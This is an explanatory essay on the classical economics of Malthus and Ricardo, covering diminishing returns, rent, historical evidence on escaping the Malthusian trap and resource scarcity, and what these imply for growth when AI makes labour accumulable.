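# Diminishing returns and AI-driven growth: what the arguments of Malthus and Ricardo imply when labour can be manufactured

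## What did Malthus and Ricardo say would stop economic growth?

The English economists Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834) and David Ricardo (1772–1823) argued that economic growth could not go on for ever because land is scarce. Families can have more children and savers can pay for more tools, but nobody can make more land, so a growing economy has to get its food from soil that yields less for each additional effort. This is an example of diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra unit of one input to add less output than the last while another input stays the same. A second worker on a wheat field adds to the harvest but does not double it, and a tenth may add almost nothing.

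Industrial countries later grew far beyond anything Malthus and Ricardo expected, and economists stopped using their theory as a forecast. Its logic is now useful for thinking about artificial intelligence (AI). Malthus and Ricardo assumed that the supply of workers grows only through births. If AI systems and robots can do people's work, firms can build this *artificial labour* as they build machines. Labour then becomes an *accumulable factor*, an input whose supply grows when people invest output in making more of it. Whether growth then speeds up or stalls depends on what remains a *fixed factor*, an input whose total supply nobody can increase, as land was for Malthus and Ricardo.

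### Population against food

Malthus wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) to answer William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected society to improve without limit. He started from the premise that unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in every period, while food grows arithmetically, by the same amount each time. He took the doubling time of an unchecked population to be twenty-five years, roughly what it had been in America. If population and food both start at 1, then after 225 years population would be 512 and food 10. Population could not reach that level, because want, disease and postponed marriage hold it down to what the food will support.

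Malthus described the adjustment as an oscillation. If a country has just enough food for seven million people and its population grows to eight million, each person gets less. More labourers compete for work, so wages fall while food becomes more expensive. Poor people put off marriage, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more workers, plough new land and manure the land they already farm, until food and population are back in proportion. Labourers then live a little better and marry earlier, and the cycle begins again.

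Economists now call this kind of economy a *Malthusian regime*. Population growth absorbs gains in output, so income per head stays near subsistence. Total output can keep rising, but an ordinary worker's living standard cannot rise for long, because higher wages lead to more people, who then compete for work and push wages back down.

Malthus gave little reason in 1798 to think that food production could increase only by a fixed amount in each period. The economist Edwin Cannan, in *The Origin of the Law of Diminishing Returns, 1813-15* (1892), found no trace of diminishing returns in the first edition of the *Essay*. Diminishing returns emerged as the explanation in 1815, from a dispute over the price of bread.

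### The Corn Law pamphlets of 1815

"Corn" in British usage meant wheat and other grain, and Britain's wars with France had made it very expensive. According to figures Cannan collected, wheat averaged 45 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in the 1770s and 99 shillings from 1810 to 1814. High prices made poor ground worth farming. Landowners brought 738 bills to Parliament for enclosing common and waste land in the twenty years to 1795, and 1,807 in the next twenty. As peace approached, they asked Parliament to keep foreign corn out. Sir Henry Parnell, who chaired a Commons committee on the question in 1813, promised that protection would eventually make bread cheaper, because more capital in farming would lower costs as it did in manufacturing. But witnesses before the committees of 1814 said that much of the new wheat came from cold clay and former waste, where it cost more to grow than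 on better land, and that farmers would abandon such ground if prices fell.

Within a few weeks at the start of 1815, Malthus, Ricardo, the lawyer Edward West and the soldier Robert Torrens all published pamphlets on the corn trade. West's *Essay on the Application of Capital to Land* (1815) put the principle of diminishing returns most directly. If £100 spent on a piece of land brings back £120, then £200 spent on the same land will bring back less than £240, perhaps £230. West's proof does not require measuring harvests. Farmers cultivate inferior land, which they would never do if the best land gave the same return for the hundredth worker as for the tenth. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) later added that, without diminishing returns, a farmer could save nearly the whole rent by giving up all but a small piece of land and farming that piece intensively.

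Machinery and the division of labour counteract diminishing returns by letting the same number of workers produce more. West therefore had to show that diminishing returns were the stronger effect. He argued that if farm labour became more productive, or merely stayed as productive, while manufacturing improved, wealth would increase "in a rapidly accelerated ratio" and the return on capital would rise every year. He thought this plainly false, because profits were lower in rich countries than in poor ones. That inference is weak because, as Cannan pointed out, West assumed far too quickly that more productive labour must mean higher profits. But his conditional claim matters apart from this proof, because it implies that in classical reasoning only the scarcity of land prevents accelerating growth.

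Malthus, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Progress of Rent* (1815), explained the difference between farming and manufacturing by comparing land to machines. When someone invents a better cotton machine, other manufacturers can copy it once the patent ends. Eventually the new machines supply the whole demand, and the price of cotton goods falls to the cost of making them on the best machines. Fields also differ greatly in productivity, but nobody can copy the best ones, so a growing population has to farm worse land too. The price of corn then rises until it covers the cost of growing it on the worst land that people need.

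### Worse land, higher rent, lower profit

Ricardo turned this account of land into a theory of how growth ends, first in the pamphlet *An Essay on Profits* (1815) and then at length in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). The theory is about how landlords, labourers and the owners of capital divide output. Landlords receive rent, labourers receive wages, and the owners of capital keep the rest as profit. In farming, the capitalist is the tenant farmer, who pays the workers and the landlord out of the harvest.

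Ricardo used "rent" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. He excluded what a tenant pays for barns, drains and fences, which he counted as profit on the landlord's investment. *Ricardian rent* is the payment to owners of a fixed factor, such as land, equal to what it yields above the worst unit in use. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays rent for it. Once some farmers have to work poorer land, competition raises the rent on good plots until a farmer earns the same on either.

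An example adapted from one of Ricardo's shows the whole process. A country has five grades of land, each with room for one worker. A worker produces 100 units of corn on the best grade and 90, 80, 70 and 60 on the successively worse grades. The subsistence wage is 60 units of corn.

| Grades in use | Output | Rent | Wages | Profit | Profit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
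| 2 | 190 | 10 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 270 | 30 | 180 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 340 | 60 | 240 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

In the row with three grades in use, the worst land yields 80, of which 60 goes to the worker, so the farmer there makes 20. No farmer on better land can keep more than that, because the landlord could find another tenant. The owner of the best grade therefore collects 20 in rent and the owner of the next grade collects 10, for a total of 30. Wages total 180 and profit 60. By the time all five grades are in use, the worst land yields just enough to feed the worker on it. Rent has risen to 100 and wages to 300, while profit has fallen to zero. Nobody has a reason to invest further, so growth stops and the economy is in what is called the *stationary state*.

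Output rises at every step in the table, but total profit climbs, levels off and then shrinks, even though farmers employ more and more capital. Ricardo pointed out this pattern in his 1815 pamphlet, using a table with eight portions of land. In his table, the rate of profit falls from 50 percent to 11 percent. Total profit rises from 100 quarters of wheat to 275 when five portions are in use and then drops to 205½ with eight, while rent rises from nothing to 314½.

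Growth would stop before profit reached zero, because investors need some return for their trouble and risk. Ricardo expected a very low rate of profit to halt investment long before the last possible worker was employed. In the example, if farmers insist on a profit of at least 10 units per worker, the economy stops growing with four grades of land in use and the fifth uncultivated.

Manufacturers use little land, but their profits fall too, because wages have to rise when food becomes more expensive. Ricardo imagined an employer whose ten men make goods that sell for £720. With corn at £4 a quarter, wages come to £240 and the employer keeps £480. If corn rises to £5 2s. 10d., wages have to rise to about £274 and profit drops to about £446, although nothing in the workshop has changed. At £20 a quarter, wages would take the entire £720. A farm's crop of 180 quarters would then be worth £3,600,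 of which the landlord would take £2,880, the labourers £720 and the farmer nothing. Ricardo said he chose all these figures "at random", so they illustrate the principle but are not evidence for it.

Ricardo's argument depends on wages staying near subsistence, and he relied on Malthus to explain why they would. He defined the "natural price" of labour as the wage at which workers can raise just enough children to replace themselves. When wages are above that level, population grows and wages fall back, and when they are below it, poverty reduces the number of workers until wages recover. Ricardo's idea of subsistence included comforts that habit had made necessary as well as physical needs. He also accepted that wages could stay above the natural price for an indefinite period if capital kept growing fast enough to stay ahead of population.

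Malthus and Ricardo described different limits on growth. In Malthus's account, higher income increases the population, which in turn lowers wages. In Ricardo's, investors' profits shrink because rent keeps rising while wages cannot fall. A country could be in a Malthusian regime for centuries while investment continued, but it would reach Ricardo's stationary state only when investment was no longer profitable.

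Malthus and Ricardo also disagreed about who gains. Malthus thought rent was a real part of national wealth, a sign that land can feed more people than it takes to farm it, and he supported limits on imports. Ricardo thought rent was only a share of the profits that farmers used to keep, and concluded that the landlord's interest "is always opposed to the interest of every other class". However, he did not think landlords made food expensive, because the cost of growing corn on the worst land sets the price of corn. If every landlord gave up all rent, bread would cost the same and some farmers would be richer.

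This theory of rent applies to more than land. Ricardo remarked that air, water and steam pressure would also earn rent if they varied in quality, were limited in amount, and could be owned. A high price alone does not prove that an input earns this kind of rent. Ricardo noted that if fashion raises the price of cloth from 40 shillings a yard to 60 or 80, clothiers make unusual profits, capital flows into the trade, and the price returns to 40. Marshall later used the term *quasi-rent* for a high return on a produced input that lasts only until supply catches up with demand. The price of corn does not come back down as the price of cloth does, because once no more good land is available, extra corn costs more to grow.

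### The same argument as an equation

Economists today would write the theory as a production function, an equation that gives total output for any quantities of inputs. A simple version is

Y = A X^a W^(1−a)

Here Y is output, X is all the inputs that can be accumulated, W is land, A is the level of technology, and a is a number between 0 and 1. In the classical version, X includes labour as well as tools, because the number of workers always grows when there is enough food. Doubling both X and W doubles output, but doubling X alone multiplies output by only 2^a, which is 1.68 if a is 0.75.

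The return on X is the extra output from one more unit of it:

dY/dX = a A (W/X)^(1−a)

With land and technology constant, every increase in X makes the ratio W/X smaller, and the return falls with it. If a is 0.75, twice as much X leaves a return 84 percent as high as before, and ten times as much leaves 56 percent. Investment stops when the return has fallen to the lowest rate that savers will accept, including the cost of replacing what wears out. Call that rate r. Setting the return equal to r gives the point at which accumulation ends:

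X* = W (a A / r)^(1/(1−a))

This is the stationary state again. Doubling the land would double the accumulation possible before growth stops. Better technology raises that stopping point more than proportionally. When a is 0.75, the exponent is 4, so a 10 percent rise in A raises the stopping point by 46 percent. A single improvement only moves the stopping point, but growth can continue without end if improvements keep coming.

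The *factor share* of an input is the fraction of total income that goes to its owners. Under competition, each input earns what its last unit adds to output, so land's share in the equation is always 1−a. In the corn example, however, it rises from zero to a quarter. The writers of 1815 disagreed about how rent's share had changed. Malthus and West both cited evidence to Parliament that it had fallen from about a third of the produce to about a fifth, even as poorer land came into use. Ricardo maintained that the landlord's share grows.

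With technology unchanged, whether the scarce input's share rises or falls depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which producers reduce their use of land, relative to other inputs, when land's relative price rises by 1 percent. In the equation above it equals one, so shares stay constant. If it is below one, the inputs are *gross complements*, like flour and ovens in a bakery. When flour is scarce, extra ovens soon add almost nothing, output hits a ceiling, and the owners of the flour take a growing share. If it is above one, the inputs are *gross substitutes*. Producers make up for the shortage by using more of the inputs they can make, the scarce input's share shrinks, and the return on X levels off above zero. If that return is high enough for people to keep saving, accumulation alone can sustain growth.

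*Total factor productivity* is the output obtained from a given bundle of inputs. It is the A in the equation and the usual measure of technology. Economists estimate its growth by subtracting the growth that inputs account for from the growth in output. If X grows by 4 percent a year and earns three quarters of income, while land does not grow at all, inputs account for 3 percent growth in output. If output grows by 4 percent, the remaining 1 percent is counted as productivity growth. The measure therefore includes everything from crop rotation to better management.

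### What the conclusion rests on

The stationary state follows from four assumptions, and Malthus, West and Ricardo were open about most of them.

- Land is essential. Ricardo thought that the other things people need "may be increased almost without limit", but saw no way to grow food without soil.
- The supply of land cannot grow. If a country could add fertile land with every increase of capital, Ricardo wrote, profits would never fall and rents would never rise.
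- Technology improves too slowly to make up for worse land. This is a claim about facts, and the support for it in 1815 was thin: some twenty years of wartime farming, along with the belief that profits fall as nations grow rich.
- Population responds to income. If better-paid families chose not to have more children, capital might still pile up until profits were low, but the workers would stay prosperous.

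Ricardo conceded that the fall of profits "is happily checked at repeated intervals" by better machinery and by discoveries in farming. In the corn example, suppose all five grades of land are in use and a new method raises the yield of each by a tenth. Output rises from 400 to 440, rent rises from 100 to 110, and farmers who were making no profit now make 30 between them, so investment can start again. Ricardo expected the relief to be temporary, since higher profits lead to more capital, more people and more demand for corn, until poorer land comes back into use. He allowed that this could take a considerable time.

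In the chapter *On Foreign Trade*, Ricardo argued that machinery and imports raise the rate of profit only when they make the goods workers buy cheaper. If wine, velvet and silk fell to half their price, rich consumers would gain, but the rate of profit would stay the same because wages would not change.

Ricardo's remedy was to import food, and he pressed Parliament to allow it. Suppose the workers on the two worst grades of land in the example make cloth instead, and the country trades it for foreign corn. The third grade is then the worst in use again. Rent at home drops from 100 to 30, which partly explains why landlords wanted the ports closed, and farmers again earn 20 on each worker they keep. Ricardo thought a small, fertile country that imported freely could accumulate a great deal of capital with little loss of profit. Such trade lets a country use other countries' land, so its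 growth is limited by the land of the whole world rather than just its own. In 1815 that limit looked remote. Ricardo agreed with Malthus that better farming could feed far more people even in Britain alone, and added "we are yet at a great distance from the end of our resources". Parliament still passed the Corn Law that year, and shut out foreign wheat whenever the home price was below 80 shillings.

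John Stuart Mill, the philosopher who restated classical economics for the next generation, kept the theory and added more exceptions. In a chapter of *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) on the tendency of profits to fall to a minimum, he listed what kept profits up: improvements in production, cheap food and materials from abroad, the export of capital, and investors' losses in business crises. Without these, Mill thought, a rich country would reach the stationary state very quickly.

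Mill expected the end of growth to be, on the whole, a considerable improvement on the Britain of his day, where people spent their lives struggling to get ahead of one another. Earlier economists had treated the end of growth as a misfortune. Mill's view depended on families limiting how many children they had, so that workers would not sink to subsistence when capital stopped growing. He thought knowledge, the arts and moral life could go on advancing in an economy of constant size, and machines might at last shorten the working day.

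## Where were the classical pessimists wrong, and where were they right?

Malthus and Ricardo were mostly right about the centuries before they wrote but mostly wrong about the two that followed. Until about 1800, better technology made populations larger and left people nearly as poor as before. Then output per head in the industrialising countries rose for generations, although the amount of land on the planet stayed the same. These countries got around the shortage of land in several ways, each of which contradicted an assumption behind the stationary state.

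### More people, hardly richer

If Malthus was right, countries with better technology or better soil should once have had more people per square kilometre than other countries, but no higher incomes. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this prediction for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. A large population may itself produce more inventions, so they measured how long ago people in each country took up farming rather than comparing technology with population directly. Societies that farmed early had a head start in writing, metalwork and transport, and still had better technology thousands of years later. As a further check, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could domesticate. Those species influenced when farming began but probably had no separate effect on population in 1500.

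The table gives their estimates for 1500, across the 31 countries for which historians have income figures.

| If this is 1 percent higher | Population density is higher by | Income per head is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | 1.34% | 0.16% |
| Productivity of land | 0.58% | 0.04% |

Both effects on population are statistically significant, but neither effect on income is. The pattern was the same in the years 1 and 1000. The finding about income is less certain than the one about population, because 31 countries are a small sample and the income figures are rough reconstructions. The effect of a longer farming history on income could plausibly be between about −0.1 and 0.4 percent, but even 0.4 percent would be less than a third of the effect on population.

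English records of builders' wages go back to the thirteenth century. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) reports that a builder's pay bought about as much in 1264 as it did on average between 1750 and 1800. In between, wages moved in the opposite direction to the number of workers. The Black Death reached England in 1348, and repeated plagues cut the population in half between 1300 and 1450. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) reports that real wages rose by 161 percent between the 1270s and the 1440s, as fewer people worked the same land. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Land rents fell and rose with the population, as Ricardo's theory of rent would predict.

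Economists disagree about how tightly this mechanism held incomes down. The plague shows that fewer people meant higher wages. A Malthusian regime also requires higher wages to increase the population, and in England that effect was weak. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. By their estimates, the population would have taken 116 years to recover half its losses after a plague, or 354 years assuming people always worked the same number of days a year.

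*Was Malthus right?* (Nicolini, 2007) found that England's population adjusted to wages as Malthus assumed only until the seventeenth century. *The Preventive Check in Medieval and Preindustrial England* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2012) used manor and parish records instead of national totals, and found stronger evidence that people married later and had fewer children in hard times. According to VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously*, most studies of pre-industrial Europe find that population responded too weakly to wages to have kept them down. However, *Malthus was right* (Madsen, Robertson and Ye, 2019) applied a new method to up to 17 countries over roughly a thousand years and found support for Malthus.

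A formula from Bouscasse and colleagues helps to reconcile these results. In their model, steady technical progress keeps the wage above the level it would have without progress, because the population never quite catches up. The gap is

ln(w/w₀) = g / ((1−a) γ)

Here w is the long-run wage, w₀ is the long-run wage with no technical progress, and g is the growth of total factor productivity per decade. As before, 1−a is the exponent on land in the production function, and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With values for England before the Industrial Revolution (1−a = 0.49 and γ = 0.09), productivity growth of 3 percent a decade would eventually double the wage, and 6 percent would quadruple it.

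Wages in a Malthusian economy could therefore stay well above subsistence for centuries while technology improved. This would explain prosperous periods such as Song China and the Dutch golden age, which *The Malthus delusion* (Persson, 2008) and other critiques have used as evidence against the theory. The "iron law of wages", which holds that pay always returns to bare subsistence, is too strong.

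Such periods were rare because technology usually improved very slowly. In *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, DeLong estimates that technology improved by about 5 percent a century before 1500, and that population growth of 10 percent a century was enough to cancel this. These figures fit a land exponent of about one half, which is close to the English estimate. England's output per head still rose by 27 percent between 1250 and 1650, according to the essay *The Malthusian Trap*, but this is only about 0.06 percent a year.

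### How industrial economies got around the land

**Technical progress.** Ricardo expected better methods to interrupt the fall in profits only temporarily. Bouscasse and colleagues find that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, then grew by about 2 percent a decade until 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Ricardo was writing just as growth picked up. According to figures in Hansen and Prescott, British output per hour of work rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989, while the population rose fivefold.

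Malthus overlooked that people can share ideas without dividing them up, as they must with land. If the population doubles, each person has half as much land, but everyone can still use the same design for a plough or an engine. In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, Jason Crawford follows the economist Paul Romer in calling this the refutation of Malthusianism. A larger population also includes more inventors, so it can raise income per head if new ideas do not become too hard to find.

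Technical progress alone did not raise wages, at least at first. Between 1730 and 1800 English productivity rose, but real wages fell slightly. Friedrich Engels later blamed capitalists for keeping the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues give a Malthusian explanation, that rapid population growth pushed wages down about as fast as better technology pushed them up. So for most of the eighteenth century, an observer who expected population growth to absorb the benefits of invention would have been right.

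**Falling fertility.** Malthus and Ricardo assumed that higher wages lead to larger families. This stayed roughly true in the first decades of industrial growth, and the British population nearly tripled between 1780 and 1870. Then the relationship reversed. British women had nearly five children on average in the 1870s but about two by the 1930s, although incomes were much higher. Other countries followed as they grew richer. Demographers call the change from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition, and they now expect the world's population to peak later this century.

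One explanation for the fall in births is that schooling became more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Ashraf and Galor favour this account, in which industry's demand for educated workers started the transition and let productivity gains go into higher incomes. Bouscasse and colleagues mention another explanation, that women gained more say within marriage. Whatever the cause, fertility fell too late to have started modern growth in Britain, but its fall stopped population from catching up afterwards.

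Britain came to rely on other countries' land for food and fibre. Ricardo had recommended importing food, and Parliament took his advice in 1846 by repealing the Corn Laws. Railways and steamships then brought in grain from the American prairies, and by 1914 Britain imported about four fifths of its wheat. Imports of fibre saved land too. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz calculated in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that replacing Britain's cotton imports of 1830 with wool would have required about 23 million acres of extra pasture.

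Europeans also emigrated to places with more land. Blanc and Wacziarg (2025) argue in *Malthusian Migrations* that high fertility left much of Europe with more workers than it could employ well, and that emigration to the Americas relieved the pressure and sped up the transition to modern growth. This emigration depended on colonisation, which took the land from the people already living on it, and it could work only once. Trade and emigration can give a single country access to more land, but they don't increase the world's total supply.

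**Coal.** Ricardo thought of land mainly as a source of food, but it was also the main source of energy. Firewood needs forest, horses and oxen need pasture and fodder, and people need crops. In 1560 these three sources supplied 88 percent of the energy used in England and Wales. The following figures, in petajoules, come from the historian E. A. Wrigley, as reported by Bouscasse and colleagues.

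| | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 409 | 1,689 |
| All other sources | 58 | 85 | 108 | 146 |
| Coal's share | 11% | 50% | 79% | 92% |

Coal was first burned for heat. The steam engine then let it produce motion too, so it could replace muscle. By 1850 coal supplied more than eleven times as much energy as all other sources combined, while taking up very little of the country's land.

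Bouscasse and colleagues measure the effect on the economy through rents. After 1760 the number of workers and the stock of machines grew very quickly, but rents rose only modestly, so land must have become less important in production. They estimate that land's exponent fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. Holding the exponent constant would raise their estimate of productivity growth in the early nineteenth century from 5 to 16 percent a decade. About two thirds of what would otherwise look like a general improvement in technology was a reduction in the need for land.

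A poor family spends most of its income on food. The price index that Hansen and Prescott use for English wages before 1800 gives food a weight of 80 percent, textiles 12.5 percent, and heating and lighting 7.5 percent, so nearly everything a labourer bought came from the land. When people get richer they eat better, but they spend most of the extra money on other things, as the statistician Ernst Engel documented for Belgian families in 1857. Americans today spend about a tenth of their income on food.

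Land is still essential for food, as Ricardo said, and everyone needs a minimum amount to eat. But as factory-made clothing, then cars, then medical care and software made up more of output, diminishing returns in farming affected a shrinking part of the economy. This shift also depended on farming becoming more productive. If food had become steadily harder to grow, families would have had to spend more of their income on it, leaving little for anything else.

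### Hansen and Prescott's model of the escape

The model in Hansen and Prescott shows how an economy could pass from stagnation to growth without any sudden change in how people behave. It has one good and two ways of making it. Family farms use machines, workers and land. Factories use only machines and workers. With the values that Hansen and Prescott chose to fit the historical record, the two production functions are

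Farm: Y = A_F K^0.1 N^0.6 W^0.3

Factory: Y = A_S K^0.4 N^0.6

K stands for machines and buildings, N for workers and W for land. Doubling the machines and workers doubles output in factories but raises it by only 62 percent on farms, because the supply of land is constant.

Each period in the model lasts 35 years, about a generation. Farm technology improves by 3.2 percent a generation, just enough for the population to grow by 0.3 percent a year without getting poorer. Factory technology improves by 52 percent a generation but starts out so unproductive that a factory could not cover its costs. In this Malthusian regime, everyone works on farms, population grows as fast as output, and both the wage w and the return on capital r stay constant.

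A factory becomes profitable when its technology passes a threshold set by the cost of workers and machines:

A_S > (r/0.4)^0.4 (w/0.6)^0.6

While everyone is farming, the right-hand side does not change, because population growth keeps wages from rising. The left-hand side grows in every generation, so it eventually exceeds the right-hand side, and some workers and capital move to factories. Within three generations, less than 1 percent of either is left on farms. Wages rise because additional workers no longer have to crowd onto the same land. In the long run, output per head grows 2 percent a year, doubling every 35 years.

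In the model, population growth speeds up until living standards have doubled, then slows, and stops when people are 18 times as rich as they were at the start. Hansen and Prescott took this pattern from historical data and did not try to explain it.

Farming never disappears from the model, but the value of land becomes tiny compared with output. Something similar happened in the United States, where farmland was worth 88 percent of a year's GDP in 1870, 20 percent in 1950 and 9 percent in 1990. Ricardo expected landlords to collect a growing share of national income, but in the United States their share fell over the twentieth century.

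The model describes the escape more convincingly than it explains it. Factory technology improves at a constant, rapid rate for generations before anyone runs a factory, and the model does not explain why. Hansen and Prescott call the transition inevitable, but this depends on their assumptions that progress never stops and that factories need no land. Real factories need metal, fuel and space. If one of these is in fixed supply and hard to replace, it takes the place of land as the fixed factor, and Ricardo's argument could apply again.

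### Forecasts of a new shortage

The economist William Stanley Jevons made this point about coal 17 years after Mill's book. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that Britain had escaped its dependence on land by using up a stock that could not grow back. Repealing the Corn Laws, he wrote, "throws us from corn upon coal". British coal use was growing by about 3.5 percent a year. At that rate it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2.6 billion in 1961, and the total burned over the century would exceed all the coal within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons expected that, before this could happen, deeper mines would make coal more expensive until British growth slowed, much as worse land did in Ricardo's theory.

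Jevons also explained why more efficient engines would not help. They make steam power cheaper, so people find more uses for it and may burn more coal in total. This effect is now called the Jevons paradox.

Jevons was right that the growth of coal mining could not last. British output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, far below his projection. But Britain did not stop growing when its coal output fell, because oil, gas and later nuclear and wind power replaced it. Jevons had considered the possible substitutes, including petroleum, and dismissed them. He reasoned soundly about growing demand for a limited stock, but he wrongly assumed that coal would remain essential.

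A century later the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse looked for signs of Ricardian scarcity in American data. If miners and farmers were being driven to worse deposits and worse soil, each ton of ore or grain should have needed more labour and capital. In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), they found the opposite. Between 1870 and 1957, the labour and capital needed per unit of output fell by more than half in farming and by more than three quarters in mining, and rose only in forestry. The best deposits did run down, but better methods of finding, digging and refining more than made up for it. This is strong evidence about the period studied but weaker evidence about the future, since costs can fall for decades before a resource runs short.

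*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, returned to the pessimistic view with a computer model of the world economy. In its standard run, industry has to devote more and more of its capital to obtaining resources as the stock runs down. This leaves too little to replace worn-out machines, and output and population collapse before 2100. The mechanism is close to Ricardo's, applied to mines rather than farmland. When the stock of resources in the model is doubled, growth lasts longer, until pollution ends it.

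The main scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* extend to 2100, so the past half-century has not refuted them, although many readers took the book to predict that metals would run out within decades. It did calculate that known copper reserves would last 21 years if consumption kept growing, but mining companies look for new reserves as they use up the old ones, and known reserves are now about three times as large as they were then. The stronger objection from economists was that the model had no prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it and look for substitutes.

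William Nordhaus, an economist and one of the book's leading critics, estimated in *Lethal Model 2* (1992) that limited resources and environmental damage would slow world growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Over sixty years, this would leave income about a sixth lower than otherwise, which is a real loss but far from a collapse. The estimate depends heavily on the share of income that goes to natural resources, and on that share not rising much.

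The best-known test of resource scarcity was a bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine. In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted, and chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, and Ehrlich's side would pay if it was lower. The world's population grew by some 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

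The result depended on the decade. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski, in *Luck or Skill?* (2010), repeated the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61 percent of the time. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, in *Luck or Insight?* (2020), compared metal prices with wages instead of with other prices, and found that Simon would have won about 70 percent of the time. Both results can be correct, because wages have risen. An hour's work buys more metal than it used to, even though metals have not become reliably cheaper compared with other goods. Metal prices also rise and fall with booms and recessions, so ten years is too short to reveal much about long-run scarcity.

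### What a small share of income can prove

The share of all income that goes to the owners of natural resources is a better measure of how much scarcity matters. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) puts this share at about 3 percent for the world, counting fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture but not urban land. It has stayed below 5 percent since 1970, with no trend up or down. Over the same period, the world's population doubled and the stock of machines and buildings grew even faster, while the use of farmland, fresh water, timber and wild fish grew much less.

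The resource owners' share of income did not rise as resources became relatively scarce. It should have risen if labour and capital were poor substitutes for resources, so Eden and Kuruc infer that the elasticity of substitution is close to one. They use the share to compare two effects of a larger population on income per head. One percent more people would reduce income per head by about 0.03 percent, because resources are shared among more people, but would raise it by about 0.3 percent through additional ideas. On these figures, the effect Malthus identified is real but is now about a tenth as large as the effect of additional ideas, which he ignored.

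It would be a mistake to conclude that a resource earning 3 percent of income can never hold back an economy with artificial labour. The share depends on how abundant the other inputs are. If S is the resource share and every other input becomes m times as abundant relative to resources, the new share follows from

S/(1−S) = (0.03/0.97) × m^((1−σ)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Starting from 3 percent, the share changes as follows.

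| Elasticity of substitution | Other inputs grow 10-fold | Other inputs grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 76% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, resource owners would go from receiving a small share of income to receiving three quarters of it, and further investment in machines would add little to output. With an elasticity of one or more, resources would stay as unimportant as they are now. The resource share in 1970 or 2020 is the same in every row, so we can't use it to tell which row is right. We would need to see how the share changes when the other inputs grow a great deal, and since 1970 they have grown only a few-fold.

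Eden and Kuruc apply their result to populations near past sizes and have little confidence in it for much larger ones. Near past sizes, the result would reverse only if the resource share rose about tenfold. If resources became half as abundant relative to other inputs, that rise would require an elasticity of about 0.2, which looks unlikely. An economy that could build workers might make resources a hundred times scarcer relative to other inputs, and then an elasticity of about 0.64 would be enough.

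The share may also have stayed flat because inventors found ways to use less of what was scarce. Eden and Kuruc cite work on fossil fuels by John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson, who found that firms can hardly replace energy with other inputs in the short run. When energy becomes expensive, however, inventors put more effort into saving it, and over time this brings its share back down. If so, the flat share depended on innovation having enough time to keep up. In a much faster expansion, shortages might develop before inventors could respond.

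### Machines have no demographic transition

Most of the ways around the land constraint could help an economy with artificial labour. AI systems might invent substitutes for scarce materials, new sources of energy might replace old ones, and people might spend their money on things that need few resources. Falling fertility is the exception. People had fewer children as they got richer because children take time and money to raise, parents wanted to educate them well, and women had more opportunities outside the home. None of these reasons applies to a company, which will build another robot or run another copy of an AI system whenever it expects the machine to earn more than it costs.

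Crawford sees this as an advantage. He worries that progress will slow if the human population levels off and the number of researchers stops growing. He suggests that AI researchers could fill the gap, since they would be quick to create and limited only by the money for chips and the energy to run them. But being able to add workers this easily also brings back the mechanism Malthus described. In the formula for English wages, γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income, and modest technical progress could keep wages high for centuries because γ was low. Machines can respond far more strongly, because a factory can deliver new ones in months, while a child takes about fifteen or twenty years to become a worker.

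Without technical progress, a machine's earnings would eventually settle at the cost of building, running and replacing it, the equivalent of subsistence. Suppose the number of machines responds to earnings a hundred times as strongly as population responded to wages in pre-industrial England. Productivity growth of 3 percent a decade, which would have doubled the English wage, would then keep a machine's earnings less than 1 percent above that cost. Much faster progress could keep earnings higher, but whenever it slowed, owners would soon build enough machines to bring them back down.

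Cheap machine labour need not make people poor, since people can own the machines or share in what they produce. But the supply of workers would no longer level off as an economy got richer. Human population growth is slowing because families choose to have fewer children as they get richer, not because food has run short. Machine owners would keep adding machines until some input in fixed supply made the next one unprofitable.

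## How fast can an economy grow if labour can be built but land cannot?

An economy that can build its own workers can grow as fast as people invest, until an input that nobody can build slows it down. How soon that happens depends mainly on how much of total income the scarce input earns and how easily other inputs can replace it. In simple growth models that quantify both effects, ordinary-looking numbers give long-run growth of 20 percent a year or more, but the economy could take more than a century to get near that rate, or could hit a ceiling on the way.

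### Labour as the scarce input

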